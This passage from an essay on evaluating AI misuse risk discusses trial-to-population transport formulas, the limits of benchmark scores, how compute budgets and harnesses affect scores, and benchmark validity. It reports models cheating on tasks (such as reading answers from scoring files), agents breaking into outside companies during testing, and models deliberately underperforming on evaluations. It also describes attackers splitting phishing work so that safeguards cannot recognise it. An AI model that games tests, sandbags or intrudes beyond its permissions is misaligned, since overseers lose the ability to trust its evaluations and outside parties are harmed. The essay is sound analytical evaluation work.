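A law firm can sample its own requests and check the results, which is better than arguing from a benchmark. Anyone worried about misuse mostly cannot do the same, because criminals keep no records for the official to inspect. Reynolds says that if nobody can test a claim, that is itself a defect in the argument for it.

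The five-point comparison is one author's proposal, and Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach already has room for it. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds replies that somebody first has to show that the links form a chain. His logic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much his method would improve real evaluations, since the law firm's results are invented.

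### Carrying a result from one population to another

When a trial's participants differ from the people who would use a released model, there is an exact way to state what the evaluators are assuming. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

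P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. "do(x)" means that the experimenters assigned the treatment rather than letting people choose it. P is the population in the trial, and P* is the one the researchers want to know about. Σ_z means the sum over all the age groups.

For the official, x is access to the model, y is a successful attack and z is the attacker's skill. Suppose that in a trial with the model, novices succeed 5% of the time and experts 40%. Half the participants are novices, so the overall success rate is 22.5%. But if 95% of the people who would attack with the released model are novices, the formula gives

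0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%

Uplift is this figure minus the success rate without the model. If novices without the model succeed 1% of the time and experts 35%, the same weights give a rate of 2.7%, so the uplift is 4.05 percentage points. The trial's own figures give 4.5 points. A trial with the wrong mix of people can therefore greatly overstate how often attackers succeed but be nearly right about how much the model helps them. Here, the two uplifts are close because the model helps novices and experts by similar amounts.

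The formula works only if people at each skill level succeed as often in the real world as in the trial, so z must capture every difference between the two populations that affects success. Access to the model also must not change z. If z were the hours an attacker spends practising, for example, the model might change it, and the official would need a different formula.

If z leaves out something relevant, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Suppose that novices who can program succeed 9% of the time and those who can't succeed 1% of the time. The trial had equal numbers of each, so its novices averaged 5%. The official would have reported an overall success rate of 6.75%, but the actual rate would be about 3% if none of the real-world novices can program and about 10.6% if all of them can.

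Using a poor proxy for the relevant difference causes a similar problem. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who know people's language skills but not their ages. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same language skills, and so respond differently to the treatment. In the cyber trial, "expert" might mean someone with a professional qualification, which many skilled criminals presumably don't have.

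To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations may differ. Leaving a place unmarked means assuming that the process there is the same in both. If researchers mark every place, they can't carry anything over from the trial. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from such a diagram whether researchers can calculate the effect in the new population. The procedure relies on the diagram being right, but data alone can't always show whether it is, because the same data can fit two diagrams that require different formulas.

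Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", partly because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. The same is true of a lot of writing about AI evaluations. The official can't judge the 6.75% from a warning that "trial participants may differ from real attackers". If the evaluators say the figure assumes that about the same share of novices can program in the real world as in the trial, she can at least ask a cybercrime investigator whether that is likely.

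### The extrapolator's circle

Checking these assumptions thoroughly could make the trial unnecessary. To confirm that novices succeed in 5% of real attacks, the official would have to observe novices attempting real attacks with the model, and she could then count their successes without the trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem, known as the **extrapolator's circle**, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers need to know that the test and the target are alike, but learning this may require them to already know what they hoped to infer.

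Steel replies that researchers can compare the two at a few well-chosen stages without knowing everything about the target. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Steel argues that scientists could check a late stage that any effect had to pass through, rather than trace every step of the toxin's effect in humans. If the effect reached that stage in humans as it did in animals, differences at earlier stages wouldn't matter.

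Evaluators might look for a similar bottleneck in cyber-attacks. For one kind of ransomware attack, this could be when malicious code runs on the victim's computers. Evaluators could test code written by the model against the security products that companies use, without knowing how each attacker would get in. The test would be useful only if attackers had to run malicious code, but some could steal data with just a stolen password.

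Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that Steel's method helps much with predictions. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new to the area. For instance, free mosquito nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing. Statistics from a region that has never had nets can't show how its residents would use them.

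An unreleased AI model is in much the same position, though the official has some experience with earlier models. To use that experience, she has to assume that criminals would respond to the new model roughly as they did to the old ones, which is doubtful if the new model can do something the old ones couldn't.

Khosrowi suggests using more qualitative evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. Residents might be mistaken or have reasons to mislead, so researchers would need to check their answers against other sources. Similarly, the official could ask investigators how criminals use existing models and what usually makes their attacks fail. She probably couldn't get a number from the answers, but she could learn that z leaves out something important.

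### Making developers state their assumptions

Developers know far more than officials do about how they tested their models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so would be unsafe, for instance by alerting attackers to a new method.

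An inability argument would need to state at least three assumptions: that the threat models are complete, that any dangerous model would pass the test tasks, and that elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more for predictions about future models, including that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable and that the evaluators' forecasts are accurate.

They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions of an inability argument when the danger is misuse by people. They don't see how anyone could currently do so for AI systems that act on their own, which might find a route to harm that no human has thought of and that doesn't require the tested skills.

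Barnett and Thiergart say that development of a high-risk system should stop unless its assumptions are very likely to hold, so disclosing the assumptions is not enough. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well today, so applying the rule strictly would halt much of the current work on the most advanced models. People who think those models could cause a catastrophe may welcome that, but others will see it as a reason to reject the rule.

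*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard, in which the evidence required depends on the claim, how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. Developers would supply evidence about a system's abilities and limits, and organisations that deploy it would have to show that this evidence applies to their circumstances. Completing a checklist wouldn't be enough. The paper calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are in dispute or an institution's incentives could undermine a credible review. All three conditions seem to apply when a company judges the dangers of its own most advanced model.

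### How much evidence is enough

A developer might complain that these demands have no end, because the evidence needed for each assumption depends on further assumptions, and a critic can always ask for another study.

Kane responds that more ambitious claims need more evidence. A developer needs little more than both models' scores on the same test to claim that a model solves more puzzles than its predecessor. Claiming that the model's release will cause fewer than five extra successful attacks a year requires evidence about elicitation, real networks, the people who would use the model and how often they would attempt attacks. The developer needs this much evidence only because the claim is so strong, and is free to make a weaker one.

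This works well for a scientist, who can publish a narrower conclusion, but the official still has to decide about the release. Refusing is also a decision, and would deprive legitimate users of the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that the consequences of using a score should affect how much evidence people require, so the official needs some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be, which she can't get from the scores.

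Someone deciding whether to release a model can sometimes narrow the decision to fit the evidence. If the developer gives the model only to ten vetted security firms, she needs evidence about how those firms will use and protect it, rather than about everyone who might use it if anyone could download it. The developer can also monitor the firms and withdraw their access.

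## The view that risk cannot be read off a model's scores

Limiting access to ten vetted security firms could make a release safer without changing the model's 40% score. Some researchers conclude that nobody can judge a model's risk without specifying who will use it, for what purpose and against which defences.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They complain that companies, researchers and policymakers nearly all assume safety is a feature of the model itself. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety doesn't make sense until somebody specifies a context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli explain that traditional safety engineers already work this way. Those engineers would assess a self-driving car for particular roads,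 speed limits and weather, whereas people working on the most advanced AI models typically ask what a model could do in general.

### The same output in different hands

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may mention only an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked page, which a language model writing the email never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But a model could avoid writing them only by refusing to write any emails, because a marketing department might ask for much the same email.

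Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who splits a phishing campaign into separate tasks such as collecting personal details from social media, choosing targets, writing messages and using stolen passwords. They say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to accept for using stolen passwords, but the other tasks could be ordinary office work, and only the attacker's own software connects them.

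The argument so far is that safeguards are limited because a model often can't recognise harmful requests, so it can't reliably refuse them. Scores could still measure risk if this is true, since a model that writes better emails also writes better phishing emails. The case against scores also depends on what happens after the model produces its output.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the hard parts of making and using a biological weapon are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A test of a model's knowledge measures none of these. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of producing a workable plan from 50% to 100%, but only 1 in 1,000 groups with a workable plan could carry it out. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk doubles but stays small because so few groups can carry out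 a workable plan, and a test of planning could not measure what share of them can.

Defences also affect risk. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites have improved over about two decades, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Defenders can use new models too. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. A model that is good at finding flaws might therefore reduce the risk to companies that use it to check their own systems but increase the risk to hospitals that don't.

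Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. How often a model produces such material when asked is close to a direct measure of harm, although the number of requests also matters. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed.

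### Probabilities without a reference class

Even if the official knew exactly who would use the model and which defences they would face, Narayanan and Kapoor would object to her calculating the probability of a catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for such a number.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use a reference class, such as past accidents involving similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, but that is accurate enough to set a price. Nobody has observed the impact of a very large asteroid, but astronomers can estimate the risk from records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that relates size to frequency and damage. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which is the only option without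 a reference class or a theory.

Proposed reference classes for human extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and there is no theory for estimating the risk comparable to the physics used for asteroids. Judgements also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

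A good record is little help with very rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the gap between their average scores is on the order of ε², where ε is the 1% floor. Random variation in the averages shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of

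1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million forecasts

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that hardly anyone had asked where the number came from.

This argument is strongest against converting a score into the probability of something that has never happened. GovAI's estimate for epidemics is a mixed case, because researchers can measure how much AI helps students in a laboratory but have very little historical evidence of how often such skills would lead to an epidemic.

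The argument is much weaker for fraud and network intrusions, because police, insurers and security companies have records of many past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The records are less useful for predicting the effect of a new model, and *AI as Normal Technology* adds that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI.

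The 2024 essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath it that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about that either, and I think the reader is right. This objection doesn't affect the essay's more modest advice that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

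### Evaluating use and effects on society

If risk depends on the setting, evaluators could study the setting too, as Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). "Sociotechnical" means treating a technology and the people around it as parts of one system. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the proposal's three layers, and the last column of the table below illustrates them with phishing.

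| Layer | What evaluators study | What they might measure for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its outputs in isolation | How persuasive its emails are |
| Human interaction | What happens when particular people use it for particular purposes | How many more employees a novice can deceive with its help |
| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and society | Whether losses from fraud rise, or people stop trusting email |

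Weidinger and colleagues treat capability tests as early signs of possible harm that aren't sufficient evidence on their own. Under their programme, the official would keep the benchmark but would also need two other kinds of evidence.

Weidinger and Kapoor both co-wrote *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), so the two lines of criticism now overlap. Other researchers want to measure defences as well as effects. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) would assess a society's resilience so that people managing AI risks can account for it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* examines where defenders could intervene in an automated phishing campaign. They might prevent the harmful use, block the initial damage or limit its consequences, and evaluators could presumably test how well each intervention works.

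In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that plans to measure specific benefits and harms of AI. It will also keep testing AI agents on long, messy tasks, so these critics still find capability tests useful.

Evaluators can test the human-interaction layer before a release by recruiting volunteers. The systemic layer is much harder to test at that stage, since some of its effects appear only once very many people use a model.

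### Deciding before there are field data

The official has to decide about the release now, before any records of attacks using the model can exist. If she ignores the 40% because it is weak evidence, she has to rely on something else, such as experience with older, less capable models, and that may be even weaker evidence.

Field data can overturn a test result. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing depended partly on doctors having already spotted the illness. A hospital can switch off a tool like this once it sees how the tool performs.

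A developer can do the same only while it controls the model. Suppose a release adds $30 million a year to losses from cyber-attacks. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and withdraws it after a month, the added loss is about $2.5 million. If people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the losses continue until defences improve enough to prevent them. Waiting for field data is therefore reasonable if the developer can withdraw the model, but risky otherwise.

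Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can control the spread of open weights. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. They would rather spend money on finding flaws in the systems of schools and hospitals, and on screening orders for synthetic biology. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, broadly accepts that widely available models could help people cause mass deaths, but thinks strict controls on access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

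A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws a new model can find. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that pre-release evaluations could give defenders this time if governments and companies do them well. But someone has to decide which models are capable enough to justify the delay, and it is hard to see how they could do that without capability tests.

### Necessary without being sufficient

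Inability arguments rely on the fact that a model's ability may be necessary for a harm even when it is far from sufficient. If a gang can attack a power grid only by finding an unknown flaw, and cannot find one without a model's help, then a model that is unable to find such flaws won't make the attack possible.

She does need to know that the gang has no other way to find the flaw, which is a fact about the gang and not the model. The conclusion also covers only one way the gang could cause harm. The gang might also use the model to write convincing emails to the grid's staff, which criminals could do without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

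Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely rule out measures in the model, since they say that training a model to refuse harmful requests has some value, including against casual attackers. They and Cullen seem to disagree mostly about how often measures in the model work.

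AI agents weaken the original argument further. An agent that chooses the target, writes the email and breaks into the account has information about most of the attack, while a model that only writes the email does not. Attackers can still divide the work among several agents, but that takes effort and loses part of the advantage of using agents. There may also be no malicious user, as in the 2026 incidents in which agents being tested broke into outside companies.

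In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at cyber-attacks. They still put much of the blame on the setting, because known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the best-known incident, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

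Their change of mind about cybersecurity is especially relevant to the official. In 2024 they reported that using openly released models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. By September 2026 they thought that more capable agents might plausibly shift the advantage towards attackers, and that this possibility justified urgent action. Evidence about what models can do had rightly changed their assessment of the risk. They had also recommended in 2024 that red teams look for early warnings of new abilities, which would be pointless if test results had no bearing on risk.

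The claim that nobody can infer risk from a score alone is much better supported than the claim that nobody can infer anything about risk from a score. The broader claim is too strong, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't consistently hold it. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, the narrower claim means that the assumptions A must include facts about users, targets and defences. If those facts stay the same, a rise in the score from 40% to 80% is a reason to expect more successful attacks, or at least to check whether defenders are ready. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the same rise may justify more caution, but nobody can derive a credible probability from it.

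The official should therefore ask for a separate assessment of each way of releasing the model. She might approve access for the ten firms, require stronger safeguards for a paid service with monitoring, and refuse a public download.

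## Whether a test score shows what a model can do

Each of those assessments would still start from the model's score of 40%. The official needs to know whether the model failed the other 60 tasks because it couldn't do them or because the testers didn't give it a good enough chance.

### What it means to have an ability

Since at least G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, some philosophers have defined a person's ability to do something as meaning that she would succeed if she tried. On this view, a sleeping locksmith can still pick locks, because she would pick them if she were awake and trying.

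A single success or failure is weak evidence of what an AI model can do. A success may be a lucky guess. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a single item because its output happened to go wrong, the wording was ambiguous or the scoring software misread the answer. The paper looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

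Even a stable pattern of failure depends on the conditions of the test, such as the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation. A better definition is that a model can do a kind of task if it reliably succeeds under *some* conditions, though this still counts successes that happen for the wrong reason. For example, a model instructed to answer "57" to everything will be right about 23 + 34, but this doesn't show that it can add.

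A model can do a certain kind of task if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. "Attempt" here doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Suppose a model writes an attack on a flawed program. If this is an attempt, the attack should change when a tester moves the flaw to another part of the program, but stay much the same when she only rewrites the programmer's comments. A model that is repeating a memorised solution will fail the first check. The tester also sets aside refusals and other outputs that weren't attempts.

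Write B for a set of conditions. Ability and inability then have different logical forms:

able: there is some B under which the model reliably succeeds

unable: there is no B under which the model reliably succeeds

Testers often use only one set of conditions, B₁. If the model reliably succeeds under B₁, it has the ability. Failure shows only that B₁ was unsuitable, since the model might have succeeded under other conditions, B₂. Barnett and Thiergart argued from examples that tests give lower bounds on ability but no reliable upper bounds. The definition explains why, since showing that a model lacks an ability would mean ruling out every set of conditions, and testers can't try them all.

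One objection is that "some conditions" is too broad. Almost any model could hack a network if the prompt contained a complete working attack for it to copy, or if the harness included a separate program that did the hacking. The boundary between the model and the harness is partly a matter of convention. One could count only the trained weights as the model, or also include any software that stays the same in every test.

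The official cares more about who could create the conditions. Let U be the set of all conditions that likely users could create while they have the model, and let s(B) be the model's success rate under conditions B. She wants to know the highest s(B) for any B in U, but the testers have told her s(B₁), the rate under one set of conditions.

### How harnesses and computing budgets change a score

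The gap between a model's test score and what it can do can be large. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that runs the model during the test) that the foundation uses for every developer's models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, because they used the same harness, but the higher score is a better guide to what Astra could do for someone with good software.

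People can improve a model after its main training. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring these improvements by how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. More recently, letting a model work for longer has become one of the most effective improvements, at least for hacking.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can process in one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular studied the effect of such caps in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. They gave some of their private hacking tasks to models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work. Both older and newer models did better with higher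 limits, but the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued to 500 million tokens, the success rate would reach about 48%. The success rate must level off somewhere below 100%, but the testers can't tell where from the part of the curve they have measured.

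An attacker can afford larger budgets. With the 50-million-token cap, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers have to pay for many attempts, and at that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. An attacker needs to pay for only one target, so a ransomware gang that hopes for $100,000 could easily spend more on a single company than testers would spend on the whole set of tasks.

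Hacking might be unusual in this respect, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested other subjects too. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same simple harness and ran each model ten times on every task. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its work grew too long for its context, it replaced the earlier part with a summary.

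| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (hard version) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by text command | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
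| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two gains of about 12 points varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but the usual budgets there were already large, so computation may still matter. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark, however, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

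An attack on a computer usually allows this kind of checking. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so the measured success rates were only lower bounds, even though the budget was many times the usual one.

The cap also distorts scores in a predictable direction, because a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

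The token cap affects "time horizons", which measure a model by the length of task, in human working time, at which it reaches a given success rate. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the cyber horizon of the best models at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rather uncertain and may be an extrapolation, because the longest of the cyber tasks AISI described in an earlier post would have taken a person 12 hours. The lower cap also made progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the horizon rose about 60% more steeply at the higher cap.

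The best test conditions depend on how testers spend the budget as well as on its size. They can spend the same budget on a single long attempt or on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them worked, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. But on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse this way than with one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues used only one harness, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve.

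### Which attempts count as successes

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that reaches the right answer by cheating. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work independently, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

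Differences that large can come from fairly small changes in the success rate. Suppose the official's model cheated on 10 of the 40 tasks it solved. Its score is 30% if the testers count those ten as failures, 33% if they leave them out and 40% if they count them as successes. A time horizon magnifies such differences. If a model's success rate falls by 10 points each time the tasks double in length and reaches 50% at 16 hours, a more generous scoring rule that adds 20 points at every length moves the 50% mark by two doublings, to 64 hours.

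Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the resulting score will be too high.

Whether an attempt should count as a success depends on what the model did. If it read the answer in the scoring software's files, the attempt shouldn't count, but the testers should close the loophole and run the task again, since the model might be able to solve it without seeing the answer. If the model broke into the target by a route the task's designer hadn't noticed, the attempt should count, because real networks have unnoticed routes too. Testers have to read the record of the attempt to tell these cases apart.

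Allowing repeated answers has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more than once raised the success rate by 25.2 points when researchers told it whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any of its answers was correct. In the runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks.

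For hacking, it seems fair to count a task as solved if any of the model's attempts succeeds, because an attacker soon learns whether an attack has worked. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus would get slower and less clear feedback. One good set of instructions among twenty would be much less useful to him, since he might have no way to tell which one was good.

### Whether tests measure the abilities they name

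Even under ideal conditions and with a sensible scoring rule, a benchmark can measure a different ability from the one in its title. Its scores may also be too imprecise to support the comparisons people make with them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 articles about benchmarks reviewed by Andrew Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. If two models score 40% and 47% on separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the models could easily be equally good.

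Ulurmak and Kurban also describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high "saturation" in 29 of them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish them. It may still measure the right thing, but a small lead on it means very little. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a partial remedy, finding that the records of models' attempts at saturated benchmarks still contain signs of how capable the models are. In some subjects, these signs were in the models' reasoning and tool use.

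In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks with a method from the social sciences. Under this method, two tests of the same trait should rank people in a similar order (convergent validity) and agree more than tests of different traits do (discriminant validity). The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the scores were too close together and four because the answer format had distorted the results.

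Benchmarks meant to measure different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often gave results as similar as benchmarks meant to measure the same one. But two safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias, might rank the models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

Desai and colleagues then checked this against individual answers, using a standard model of test-taking:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

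where θ is the ability of the AI model and b is the difficulty of the item. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted this equation once with a single θ for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers that they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same name and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same name. The largest improvement, 0.062, was between refusal and "over-refusal", the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Those two really do seem to be different traits, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

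The format of a test also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using an AI model to grade the answers was a better predictor of agreement between two benchmarks than testing the same concept.

BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, can end up measuring reasoning instead. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Developers often report these scores as their only evidence about bias.

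These results don't show that most benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated traits, and capability benchmarks could agree strongly because a general ability helps with all of them. The study also left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so it didn't cover the long hacking tasks that matter most to the official. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, also cites evidence that safety scores correlate strongly with general capability.

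The official could likewise check whether the cyber benchmark predicts success on other hacking tests better than a mathematics benchmark does. If it doesn't, her model's 40% score is mostly evidence that the model is generally capable. That would still be a reason for caution, but she couldn't use the score to decide which kinds of attack to worry about.

To do this, the official would need the results for each task, not only the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data should be public by default and presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Publishing everything seems unwise for tests of dangerous capabilities, since the tasks could end up in training data or help attackers. But developers and testers could show the official the results in private.

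### The elicitation assumption

Any mapping that treats a test score as a limit on what users can do relies on an assumption about elicitation: the testers' effort at least matches what users will apply during the period that the assessment covers. In the earlier notation,

s(B₁) ≥ s(B) for every B in U

"Effort" has to mean how much someone gets out of the model, not how much they spend. Testers could spend ten times as much as any criminal and still get less because they lack one useful tool.

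An inability argument requires this strict form of the assumption, apart from any safety margin, but a numerical risk estimate can use a weaker one. If the official thinks users will raise the success rate from 40% to about 55%, she can use 55% in her calculation, but she still needs evidence for the 15-point increase.

The period matters because U grows as people write better harnesses and computation gets cheaper. If the price of a token fell tenfold, an attacker could buy 3.3 more doublings with the same money, which would be worth about 18 points in AISI's illustration. If the model can be downloaded publicly, the period never ends, and U also includes everything people can do by retraining the model. The assumption is much easier to defend if only ten security firms have access for six months.

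The best evidence that a test score shows what a model can do would be a score that stops rising when the model gets a larger budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget rises. But the test itself can also cause a plateau. For example, a limit on the number of turns may stop the model long before it runs out of useful approaches. The evidence would be much more convincing if several teams with different harnesses each found a plateau than if only one did.

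A test score can understate what a model can do. If the score is still rising at the test's computation limit, users who can afford more computation can get better results immediately. All ten models were still improving at the limit on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. A better public harness can also improve results after the model's release. A model might deliberately underperform in a test, and then more computation alone may not reveal what it can do.

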